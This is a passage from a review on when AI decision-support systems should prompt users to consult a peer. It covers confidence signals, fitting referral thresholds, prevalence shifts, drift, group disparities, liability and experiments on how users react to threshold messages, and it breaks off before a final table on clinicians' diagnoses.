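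Customers can instead ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared this with stated confidence and an internal signal. The expected calibration errors were too close to tell apart (0.043 for agreement, 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.037 for the internal signal), but agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy, so a threshold applied to a high-resolution signal can better separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. The pooled comparison used different questions for each signal, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

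Calibration error alone would have given a designer no reason to prefer any of these signals. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports the AUC, which avoids this problem. Agreement between repeated answers cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Predicting that experts will disagree

A designer can predict whether experts would disagree about a case instead of using the system's confidence. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) predicted disagreement over photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for eye disease caused by diabetes. More than 20% of the photographs with several grades had grades on both sides of the cutoff for sending the patient to a specialist.

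One of their measures of disagreement is the probability that two grades, drawn at random from those a photograph received, will differ:

disagreement = 1 − Σ *p*ₗ²,

where *p*ₗ is the share of doctors who gave grade *l*. If two doctors give a 2 and one gives a 3, the disagreement is 1 − (4/9 + 1/9), or 0.44.

There are two ways to predict this number for a new photograph. The indirect way is to train a classifier to predict the distribution of grades and then calculate the disagreement from its output. The direct way is to train a model to predict the disagreement itself.

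Raghu and colleagues prove that the indirect way overestimates disagreement on average when doctors have information about the patient that the classifier lacks. For example, two equally common kinds of patient might have identical-looking photographs, but doctors who know the medical history all recognise the first kind as healthy and the second as diseased. A classifier given only the photograph predicts an even split, which gives a disagreement of 0.5, although the doctors never disagree. A model trained directly on disagreement would learn to output 0.

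In this example, any doctor with the history can settle the case, so a prompt to consult a peer would waste the peer's time. Yet the system's recommendation would be no better than chance. Predicted disagreement can therefore be a good guide to whether a peer would add anything, even when it doesn't reliably show whether the user should trust the system.

On real photographs, the direct way was slightly better. Its AUC for picking out photographs with high disagreement was 78.1%, compared with 76.6% for the best indirect model. Raghu and colleagues also used a smaller set of photographs on which three doctors had discussed the case and agreed on a grade. The models had to predict when the majority of individual grades would differ from that agreed grade, and the AUCs were 81.0% for the direct way and 79.0% for the indirect way. When the models ranked these photographs by how much they needed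 attention, the direct models did about as well as a ranking based on grades from five doctors, and the indirect models did about as well as one based on four.

This signal does not depend on the system's confidence, so it could flag a case on which the system is confidently wrong. Raghu and colleagues did not test that, and no doctor in their study received a prompt. The signal would miss errors that experts share, because the experts would not disagree on those cases.

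When doctors disagree strongly about a case, each peer is also less likely to be right. If 60% of doctors would get a case right, a randomly chosen peer has a 60% chance of being right, and the majority of three independent peers has about a 65% chance. In such cases, a discussion among several doctors may be more useful than one colleague's opinion.

### Performance on similar past cases

A third possible signal is how often the system was right on similar past cases. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) built such a signal for a program that predicts whether a Californian earns more than $80,000 a year. The program was right 80% of the time on new cases. They trained a simpler model, a decision tree, to predict whether the program would be right about a given person. Each branch of the tree ends in a group of similar people, and the signal is the share of that group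 for whom the program was right.

They then asked 272 people to make 40 such predictions each. One group worked without the program and four worked with it, under different conditions:

| What users saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Recommendation only | 79.0% |
| Recommendation, after being told that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Recommendation and confidence | 82.5% |
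| Recommendation, accuracy on similar people and overall accuracy | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article by some of the same researchers and others, recommends the similar-case signal to doctors and calls it especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

The original results do not support that description well. Both the similar-case signal and ordinary confidence made users more likely to follow the program when it was wrong and the signal was misleadingly high. The odds that they followed it were 1.9 times as high with the similar-case signal as with the recommendation alone, and 2.8 times as high with ordinary confidence. The similar-case signal may have done less harm, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

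The experiment also could not show which signal finds more errors. Behzad and colleagues chose cases in which confidence and accuracy on similar people were either both above 80% or both below it, so an 80% threshold would have picked the same cases with either signal. The study compares two ways of presenting reliability to a user. Choosing a signal for a referral threshold requires comparing the two on cases where they differ.

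There are also practical difficulties. Behzad and colleagues trained the tree on the same data the program had learned from, where it was right 90% of the time, so a hospital would do better to use cases that are new to the system. There may also be few similar cases. If the system was right on 18 of 20 similar patients, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 70% to 97%, a range that can easily include a threshold.

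### The AI's confidence compared with the user's

An AI that is 60% confident may be a poor adviser to a user who is right 90% of the time on similar cases, but a good one to a user who is right half the time. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimated each user's chance of being right and compared it with the AI's.

The task was again to predict people's incomes. Each user first judged 20 cases alone. A program inferred simple rules from those answers, such as "over 30 and a manager means a high income", and the user could correct the rules. For each new case, the program found the ten most similar cases with known answers, applied the user's rules to them and calculated how often the rules were right. The less similar a case was, the less it counted and the closer its contribution moved to 50%, the accuracy of a guess.

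In a test with 30 people, Ma and colleagues looked at cases where only one of the two, the user or the AI, was right. Comparing the two estimates correctly identified which one in 76.4% of these cases, compared with 66.7% for a threshold of 0.7 on the AI's confidence. They had also considered asking users how confident they were, but in a small study those answers were unrelated to accuracy.

Their main experiment had 293 participants and an AI that was right 70% of the time. Users were right 72.1% of the time alone and 72.0% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Three other designs used the comparison:

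- Showing both estimates led to an accuracy of 75.8%.
- Asking for the user's own answer first, whenever the user was more likely to be right, led to 76.7%.
- Hiding the recommendation in those cases, and showing only an explanation, led to 75.4%.

Only the second design was clearly better than showing the AI's confidence, and the evidence for the other two was weaker. On cases where the AI was wrong with a confidence above 0.7, the first two designs were significantly better than showing confidence. This is some of the most direct evidence that a signal other than the AI's confidence can help with confident errors, though the task was simple, with five facts per case.

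Ma and colleagues used the two estimates to choose between the user and the AI, without the option of consulting a peer, so a referral threshold would have to use them differently. One option is to refer the user to a peer only when the higher estimate falls below the threshold. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right and the user 90%, the user can decide alone. If both have a 60% chance, a peer who is right 80% of the time could help.

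### Why calibrated confidence can mislead a careful user

Users who have their own view of a case combine it with the AI's. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that perfectly calibrated confidence can make it impossible for a rational user to combine the two views optimally. They define a rational user as one who, if willing to act at some level of confidence, would still act if the AI's confidence, the user's own confidence or both were higher.

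A made-up example shows how this can happen. For each of 200 cases, an AI estimates either a 40% or a 60% probability that acting is right, and the user leans either for or against acting. The table shows how often acting was right.

| | AI says 40% | AI says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| User leans against | 5 of 50 (10%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| User leans in favour | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since action was right in 40 of the 100 cases in the first column and 60 of the 100 in the second. The user's leaning is also informative, because action was right in 55 of the 100 cases where the user was in favour and 45 of the 100 where the user was against. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best policy is to act only when the user and the AI disagree, which gives 150 right decisions. But no rational user would act when only one of them is in favour and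 then refuse when both are. The best such a user can do is act unless both are against, which gives 140 right decisions.

This can happen in practice because the user has information that the AI lacks. The AI's confidence is then calibrated on average over all users' views, but not among the cases where a user holds a particular view.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence aligned with the user's if action is never less likely to be right when both confidence scores are at least as high. In symbols, for AI confidence *b* ≤ *b*′ and user confidence *h* ≤ *h*′,

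P(action right | *b*, *h*) ≤ P(action right | *b*′, *h*′).

They prove that if this condition holds, some rational policy is the best one. If it holds only approximately, the loss is at most proportional to the size of the violation. A designer can achieve alignment by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the AI would replace its 40% and 60% with 10%, 80%, 70% or 40%, depending on the user's leaning.

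The correction also changes which cases trigger a prompt. With a referral zone from 0.35 to 0.65, the original AI would prompt a consultation on all 200 cases, while the corrected one would do so only on the 50 cases at 40%. The correction requires users to give their own view before they see the AI's output, and the designer needs enough past cases at each level of user confidence. It also helps little if users' confidence is as uninformative as it was in the small study by Ma and colleagues.

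Evidence that alignment matters in practice is limited. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people on four tasks. Users and the AI together outperformed the AI alone on only one task, recognising cities from photographs, and that task also had the best alignment. The tasks differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that better alignment caused the better result.

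*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a more direct test. Its 703 participants guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 after seeing 21 of the cards and then an AI's confidence that the drawn card was red. In three groups, the AI was perfectly calibrated, and the experimenters varied alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. When participants' first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. A fourth group saw the same cards as the worst-aligned group, but the experimenters corrected the AI's confidence by multicalibration. The correction reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points.

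## How are thresholds fitted to real data and kept up to date?

Once a hospital has chosen a signal, it can fit the two thresholds to its own past cases. For each case, it needs the system's output and the right answer, and for some cases it also needs a peer's answer.

### Fitting a pair of thresholds

Fitting a threshold starts with calibration. The hospital takes cases that the system did not learn from, sorts them by the system's output, and counts how often action was right at each level. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* treats this check as necessary for any threshold on a model's confidence. The calibration must also apply to the decision that the user makes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that calibrated confidence in each piece of text does not guarantee calibrated confidence in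 the whole document. If each of ten entries has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the document has only about a 90% chance of being error-free.

Next, the hospital decides how much weight to give a miss, a false positive and a consultation, and estimates the peers' sensitivity and specificity. It can then try many pairs of thresholds. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, combined 30 lower thresholds with 30 upper ones and plotted each of the 900 pairs by its performance and the share of cases it sent to a human. The best pairs form a curve, so a designer can find the share of cases that people can review on one axis and read off the matching pair. Their system defers to a human between the two thresholds and decides alone outside them, but the same method works for referring users to peers.

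To illustrate the steps, suppose a hospital has 1,000 past cases and uses the penalties from the earlier worked example: 10 for a miss, 5 for a false positive and 0.5 for consulting a peer who is right 90% of the time.

| Output | Cases | Action was right | Expected saving per consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 300 | 3% | None |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 150 | 14% | 0.33 |
| 0.20 to 0.35 | 100 | 25% | 1.38 |
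| 0.35 to 0.50 | 80 | 45% | 1.53 |
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 70 | 60% | 0.70 |
| 0.65 to 0.80 | 100 | 75% | None |
| Above 0.80 | 200 | 95% | None |

Adding up the losses for different zones gives the trade-off:

| Referral zone | Consultations | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,085 |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 150 | 914 |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 180 | 826 |
| 0.20 to 0.65 | 250 | 777 |
| 0.10 to 0.65 | 400 | 727 |
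| 0.10 to 0.80 | 500 | 740 |

The zone from 0.10 to 0.65 has the lowest loss, but if the peers have time for only 200 consultations, the best choice is 0.20 to 0.50. Returns diminish quickly, because the first 180 consultations reduce the loss by 260, while going from 250 to 400 reduces it by only another 50.

The best pair of thresholds depends on how performance is measured. For plain accuracy, Muric and Minton show that the most useful cases to review are those closest to 0.5. They also use F1, which combines the share of positive decisions that are right with the share of actual positives that the system finds. Using F1 generally moves the best review zone lower. Another of their measures counts only true positives. A sensible measure has to include both false positives and false negatives, because a designer could maximise true positives alone by approving every case without review.

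Muric and Minton also applied the method to a real program that matches database records. They estimated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs sent to review. They had no correct answers to check this against, so the estimate assumes that the program's scores were calibrated and that the reviewers made no mistakes.

### How certain is the chosen pair?

In the made-up example, action was right in 21 of the 150 cases with outputs from 0.10 to 0.20. The 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 9% to 20%. A consultation is worthwhile only above 11%, so these cases are too few to determine whether the zone should include them. A hospital can show this uncertainty by repeating the sweep on many random resamples of its cases and reporting how much the best pair of thresholds varies.

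Extreme thresholds need the most data. Yu and colleagues trained a model to predict a river classifier's errors from six kinds of signal. The model ranked the errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, with an AUC of 0.889 compared with 0.869. But its average cost per day was higher, at 0.57 compared with 0.42 for Chow's rule, where 1 is the cost of one review. It sent 44% of days to review, while Chow's rule sent 31%. The cost assigned to a missed warm day was so high that the model had to detect risks of around 1%, and it had only 1,195 days of data to learn from.

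Testing a pair of thresholds on the cases used to choose it makes the pair look better than it is. In a mammography study described by the Radiological Society of North America, researchers avoided this by dividing the patients into two equal groups, choosing the thresholds on one and testing them on the other. The resulting mix of AI and human reading found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 screenings and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000, rates similar to those from the usual reading by two radiologists.

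### Guessed thresholds

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no large clinical dataset has yet supported their placeholder thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55. They would have hospital ethics committees set the real values according to each department's tolerance for risk and keep testing how sensitive the results are. An ethics committee can reasonably decide how much worse a miss is than a false positive, but it cannot learn by deliberating how often a peer is right or what an output of 0.45 means at its hospital.

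Guessing can be expensive. In the made-up example, a round zone from 0.35 to 0.65 saves 171, while the fitted zone from 0.20 to 0.50 saves 260 with only 30 more consultations. Yu and colleagues tested two hand-crafted rules on their river data:

| Rule | Days sent to review | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| First hand-crafted rule | 74.8% | 1.24 |
| Second hand-crafted rule | 55.1% | 0.81 |
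| Automatic decision, with a single cut adjusted for costs | 0% | 0.60 |
| Chow's rule | 31.0% | 0.42 |

Both hand-crafted rules did worse than adjusting a single threshold with no reviewer. A designer should therefore fit the single threshold first, then check that adding a referral zone improves on it.

The costs in the table are for perfect reviewers. When Yu and colleagues simulated reviewers who were right 70% of the time, their method had a cost of 1.99 per day if it was set up for perfect reviewers and 1.56 if it used the true figure. The automatic decision at 0.60 was still far better than either.

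### Fitting the thresholds to the peers' time

With fixed thresholds, the number of consultations varies from day to day. A hospital can instead fix the number and let the thresholds vary. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction*, which concerns students at risk of dropping a course, draws a related distinction between abstaining when confidence is low, which avoids uncertain decisions, and raising alerts for a set share of students, which fixes the workload but picks those at the highest risk. A hospital that fixes the number of consultations should still pick the cases with the largest expected saving, because the highest-risk cases may be clear-cut.

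Filling the peers' time completely would cause delays, because prompts arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, a peer who can handle 20 consultations a day answers after a quarter of a day on average when 16 requests arrive daily, and after a full day when 19 do.

When people can review very few cases, the choice of cases matters more. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) compares ways of choosing 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of cases for human review. It proposes a score that predicts what the human reader might say and how much that answer would improve the decision. The paper predicts that choosing cases by this score will beat choosing those nearest the single threshold only when the reader's answers can change decisions.

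### Prevalence

A pair of thresholds that works in one department can fail in another where the condition is rarer. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, studied a commercial program that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Five other AI models judged each scan, and the researchers used the share that agreed with the program as a measure of confidence. If the program reported a bleed, agreement of 40% or less produced a warning to have less confidence in the result. If it reported no bleed, the warning appeared only when all five models disagreed with it. The researchers set these thresholds using radiologists' feedback and the program's accuracy at each level of agreement.

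They then resampled their 2,919 scans to imitate places where 30%, 15% or 5% of scans show a bleed. They assumed that radiologists would correct every error they were warned about, and compared the relative gain in accuracy with the rate of false alarms, meaning warnings about correct reports. When the program reported a bleed, the gain was far larger than the false-alarm rate at every prevalence. When it reported no bleed, the result depended on prevalence:

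| Scans that show a bleed | Relative gain in accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that these warnings had a net benefit only at 30% prevalence, although the two figures at 15% are almost equal. They count a false alarm as heavily as a missed bleed. At 5% prevalence, 98% of the program's "no bleed" reports were already right, so the warnings corrected about 0.4 misses per 100 reports and caused 1.4 unnecessary reviews, or three to four for each bleed found. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a consultation, as in the worked example, the warnings are worthwhile at all three prevalences.

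It is also unclear which departments would benefit. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* links the net gain to emergency departments and reports that it disappears at the lower prevalence typical of inpatients and outpatients. But in the study's own count of 8,935 scans at Stanford, bleeds appeared in 34.77% of inpatient scans, 9.09% of outpatient scans and 6.52% of emergency scans. By these figures, the net gain would be among inpatients. A hospital should count its own cases before it adopts thresholds set for a department with a similar name.

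If only the prevalence differs, and sick and healthy patients otherwise look the same to the system, a designer can correct the probabilities without new training. For an old prevalence π and a new one π′, a calibrated output *p* becomes *p*′, where

*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

For example, an output of 0.35 at 30% prevalence corresponds to a probability of only 0.06 at 5% prevalence. A hospital that leaves the outputs uncorrected would have to move the worked example's zone from 0.11–0.73 to 0.49–0.96.

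### Recent work on chest X-rays and mammograms

Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, describe a program that looks for several diseases on a chest X-ray and leaves uncertain findings to clinicians. One version measures uncertainty by entropy. For a finding with probability *p*, this is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

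which is highest at 0.5. A limit of 0.88, for instance, withholds findings with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. Entropy is symmetric around 0.5, so on calibrated probabilities this rule cannot produce the lopsided zone that unequal costs require.

*AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports the results of what appears to be the later journal version. The researchers set the entropy limit from quantiles of past cases, using either one limit for all diseases or a separate limit for each. Withholding 30% of findings reduced the balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate, by 7 to 9 percentage points on one public dataset. This was a relative reduction of 25–36%, which implies that the balanced error was still at least 12% among the findings the program kept. The result concerns which cases a threshold selects and doesn't measure whether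 clinicians got the withheld findings right.

At the RSNA conference that ended on 3 December 2026, Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School and colleagues presented a test of an AI tool that sorts mammograms into three zones. The tool tells radiologists that its positive or negative result is reliable, or that they should rely on their own assessment. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports these results:

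| Reading method | Cancers found | All-clears that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Radiologist with ordinary AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| Radiologist with three-zone AI | 95% | 94.6% |

(The article's summary gives 93% instead of 95%.) Specificity did not differ significantly. The design is close to a referral zone, except that radiologists in the middle zone rely on their own judgment instead of consulting a colleague.

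A third of the unassisted all-clears in these figures were wrong, so the test must have contained far more cancers than a typical screening population. Fewer than 1% of women in such a population have cancer, so nearly every all-clear is right, even from a poor reader. Thresholds fitted to the test cases would need correcting for prevalence before a screening clinic could use them.

### Unequal effects on different groups

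A threshold can work well on average and badly for some patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examined classifiers that answer only when their confidence is above a threshold. On all five datasets, raising the threshold improved average accuracy on the answered cases, but accuracy rose less for the group where it was lowest than for the others, and sometimes fell.

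One classifier judged whether a sentence follows from another. When it answered only the more confident half of cases, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. When the task was to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose, so higher confidence meant a greater chance of error for that group.

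Jones and colleagues also studied the detection of fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition may still be undiagnosed. Some of their doctors would receive a confident all-clear, and a referral threshold would not prompt them to consult a colleague.

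Calibrating each group separately helps when the same output corresponds to different probabilities for different groups. Jones and colleagues instead trained the classifier for similar accuracy across groups before applying any threshold. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy for every group, but the training required knowing which group each example belonged to.

The monitor for brain scans has a similar problem. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because the training data underrepresented some groups or differed from the test population. A hospital can look for such gaps by comparing each group's error rate outside the zone. The share of cases referred is less informative, because a group with many confident errors may receive few prompts.

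### Drift

When scanners, patients or treatments change, fixed thresholds may refer a different share of cases. A hospital can treat a rise in that share as a sign that something has changed, but the share can also stay steady while the model becomes less accurate. Yu and colleagues applied their river classifier to ten new sites, where it was wrong on 34–83% of days. It was much less accurate than at the original site but not much less confident, so Chow's rule sent between 8.2% and 35.6% of days to review at the new sites, compared with 31.0% at the original one.

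Yu and colleagues also tested a check that measures how far each day's data lie from the training data. It flagged every day at all ten sites, so every day went to review. Reviewing every day is safe if the reviewers are good and have the time, but the check no longer selects cases. They conclude that a system in this state needs local calibration before anyone relies on it for long.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports a milder case. A classifier of digestive tract images was right on all of the most confident quarter of cases when the test images were a random sample of the dataset. When the test involved a shift in image resolution, its accuracy on the most confident quarter was 85%. It rarely raised false alarms among these cases but missed 39% of the abnormal ones. A hospital that tracks only overall accuracy outside the zone could overlook this rise in misses.

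Correct answers often arrive late, so researchers look for warning signs that don't depend on them. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking how often their five models agree with the monitored program. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* tests whether such signals predict a real loss of performance on chest X-rays, because a change in the images can be easy to detect but harmless.

The surest check is to have peers review a random sample of cases that produced no prompt. If they review only the referred cases, the hospital can't tell how often the system is wrong when it gives no prompt. The sample has to be fairly large, because five errors in 100 such cases are compatible with a true error rate from 2% to 11%. The hospital can use the same cases to recalibrate the system's outputs and repeat the threshold sweep.

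### Who should set the thresholds?

A company that sells an advisory system could set the thresholds itself, but its interests may differ from the hospital's. Yang (2025) models this conflict in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*. A provider sees a calibrated score and chooses what advice to send. The user can pay for a review before making the decision, and shares the losses from errors with the provider. Because starting a review is costly, the user pays for one only when the advice leaves enough doubt.

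In Yang's model, the provider does best by designing the advice around the points at which the user starts or stops paying for reviews. The provider may therefore send the same message for cases on both sides of the threshold between acting and not acting. The wrong cases may then get a review, and the user and the algorithm together can do worse than the better of the two alone, even if the user makes no psychological errors.

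The costs from the worked example can illustrate this. Suppose the provider and the user each bear half the losses from errors, while the user alone pays for consultations. Two cases have probabilities of 0.08 and 0.80. If the provider reports these numbers, the user decides both cases without consulting anyone, and the expected loss from errors is 1.80. If the provider calls both cases "uncertain", the user treats each as having a probability of 0.44 and consults a peer on both. The expected loss from errors falls to 1.44, which saves the provider 0.18. But the consultations cost the user 1.00, so the total rises to 2.44, compared with 1.80 from following the algorithm without consulting anyone.

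Yang finds that shifting liability towards the user reduces these distortions. In the example, if the user bore all the losses from errors, the provider would gain nothing from vague advice and the user would consult more appropriately. A user who bears half the losses but the full cost of consulting should rationally consult only between 0.16 and 0.64, although consulting between 0.11 and 0.73 would minimise total loss.

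This is a theoretical argument for one side of a trade-off. Yang's model treats the algorithm as fixed, but a company with less liability may have less reason to make its product accurate. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies how to share liability when the manufacturer also chooses the system's accuracy and price.

Fang and colleagues would require vendors to enable performance monitoring as a condition of deployment. Vendors are reluctant to reveal how their models work, so Fang and colleagues suggest independent oversight, for example through the American College of Radiology's accreditation of imaging facilities. Hospitals could also ask for the calibrated score along with the advice. They could then fit their own thresholds, and the vendor would have less opportunity to influence consultations through the wording of its advice.

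## How does a threshold message change what users decide?

A threshold message can change a decision before any colleague gives an opinion. Users who see the message may examine the case more carefully or distrust good advice, while those who don't see it may check less carefully. In the main experiments on these reactions, users had nobody to consult, so the results cover only the first step of a referral, which is the user's reaction to the message.

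### Replacing a risk score with a single cut

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 149 loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or deny real loan applications. The specialists saw details such as the applicant's income, time in the current job and credit scores. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision, which meant approving applicants who had repaid on time and denying those who had not. An AI trained on data from 300,000 applicants estimated each applicant's probability of repayment.

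Each specialist went through five conditions in random order and made ten decisions in each. In three of the conditions, the specialist saw only whether the AI's estimate was above or below a threshold.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's probability | 69.8% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
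| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% message led to better decisions than every other condition, including the full probability, which contains more information. Some of its 4-point advantage over the full probability came from differences in which applications people happened to see. When Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for this, the advantage was 2.9 points and still statistically significant. Specialists were also faster with the 50% message, spending 42.6 seconds on each application, about 7% less than with the full probability.

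The specialists would have done better if they had followed the AI every time. Approving everyone whose estimate was above 50% would have been right 82% of the time, compared with 66% for approving every applicant.

### Why less information helped

The AI used everything the specialists could see, and their own impressions added nothing to its estimate, but they still gave those impressions a lot of weight. Hiding the exact number can partly correct for this, as a made-up example shows.

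Suppose a specialist averages the AI's estimate of the chance that an applicant will repay with their own, and approves the loan if the result is above 50%. For one applicant, the AI's estimate is 60% and the specialist's is 30%. The average is 45%, so the specialist turns down someone who would probably repay. With the 50% message, the specialist learns only that the AI's estimate is above 50%. If the AI's estimates for such applicants average 80%, the specialist averages 80% with 30%, gets 55% and approves the loan.

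The message can also make a decision worse. If the AI's estimate is 95% and the specialist's is 10%, the specialist would approve after seeing the number (an average of 52.5%) but not after seeing the message (45%). Hiding the number therefore helps overall only if it improves more decisions near the cut than it worsens far from it. It did help overall in the experiment, mainly by leading specialists to approve creditworthy applicants they would otherwise have turned down.

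The position of the threshold matters because it determines which cases get the same message. With a threshold of 70%, an applicant at 65% gets the same "No" as one at 10%. With a threshold of 30%, an applicant at 35% gets the same "Yes" as one at 95%. The specialists took the threshold into account, and a "Yes" at 70% persuaded them more often than a "Yes" at 30%. But they could not tell from the message how far an applicant was from the threshold.

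Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the best cut is close to the point at which someone who knew only the AI's output would switch from denying to approving. They assume that moving the cut slightly hardly changes who follows the message, and that the people who follow it have cases much like everyone else's. The switching point is the single cut derived earlier from how bad each of the two errors is, and it is 50% here because the errors were equally bad.

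Users may not choose this threshold if they can set their own. When Dreyfuss and Hoong asked specialists for their preferred threshold, many picked one above 50%. Given a choice of format, 69 chose the full probability, 45 a yes-or-no message and 35 no AI.

The benefit also varied between people. Compared with having no AI, the 50% message raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6, although the two groups were about equally accurate without AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that setting each specialist's threshold from past decisions would add another 2.5 points. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered a follow-up, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, to test personal thresholds with 200 to 300 loan specialists, but the registry entry lists no results.

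### From one cut to three levels

The experiment used a single threshold and no referral, so its benefit may not carry over to a referral zone. The 50% message helps because it groups an applicant at 60% with much stronger ones. A referral zone from 40% to 65% would group the same applicant with other doubtful cases. If their estimates averaged about 50%, the specialist in the example would average 50% with 30%, get 40% and deny the loan. Any improvement would then have to come from the consultation.

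American mortgage lenders already receive messages with three levels. Dreyfuss and Hoong mention underwriting programs that sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible", and leave the final decision to the lender.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online experiment in which members of the public judged whether statements were true. Participants could search the web. One form of AI help was a "stoplight" that reduced the AI's estimate to three levels, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true". People were about as accurate with the stoplight as with the exact estimate, and significantly less accurate with no AI.

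Detail therefore mattered little in this task, and removing it did not help. The result may differ from the loan experiment's because people who can search the web may find something the AI lacks, which makes giving weight to their own view less of a mistake. The stoplight appeared as one of three probabilities, without colours or words, so the experiment measured the effect of losing detail. It cannot show how people react to a label such as "uncertain" or to a suggestion to ask someone.

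### Telling users that the AI has deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested such a label in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. Their AI looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and deferred to people when its score fell between two fitted thresholds. They showed 80 of the deferred photographs to 198 people and varied whether the accompanying message mentioned the deferral, the AI's prediction, both or neither.

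| | Deferral not mentioned | Deferral mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% right | 61.9% right |
| Prediction shown | about 56% right | about 59% right |

(The bottom row is calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.) Telling people that the AI had deferred to them raised accuracy by 3 percentage points on average, perhaps because they concentrated harder when they expected a difficult photograph. Showing them the AI's prediction lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

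The condition in the bottom right cell is the closest to a referral prompt, because the user sees the advice together with a sign of doubt. Accuracy there was hardly better than with no message. If this holds elsewhere, a hospital that shows borderline advice along with a flag could lose most of the flag's benefit, unless a colleague's input makes up for the loss.

The prediction did harm because people struggled with the same photographs as the AI and were more easily influenced when unsure. Showing the prediction without mentioning the deferral raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the AI had classified correctly, but lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had misclassified.

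Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. If the two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help once the AI was right on more than 63% of the cases in the zone. Their AI was right on about 58% of all the photographs it deferred, so hiding its predictions would still have been slightly better. The eye program described earlier was right on 75% of the cases in its zone, which would favour showing the advice. The choice between referral and deferral depends partly on how accurate the advice is in the zone, which a hospital can measure from past cases.

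### When clinicians read silence as "no"

A deferral message can also change which errors people make. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. The three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which can occur together and each need their own treatment. An AI scored every patient from 0 to 100 for each cause.

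The clinicians first treated three patients without the AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw every score. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong scores and a few correct ones with the message "the model defers to you". About 11% of these hidden scores were correct. For both groups, the results below cover only the diagnoses whose scores were hidden from the second group.

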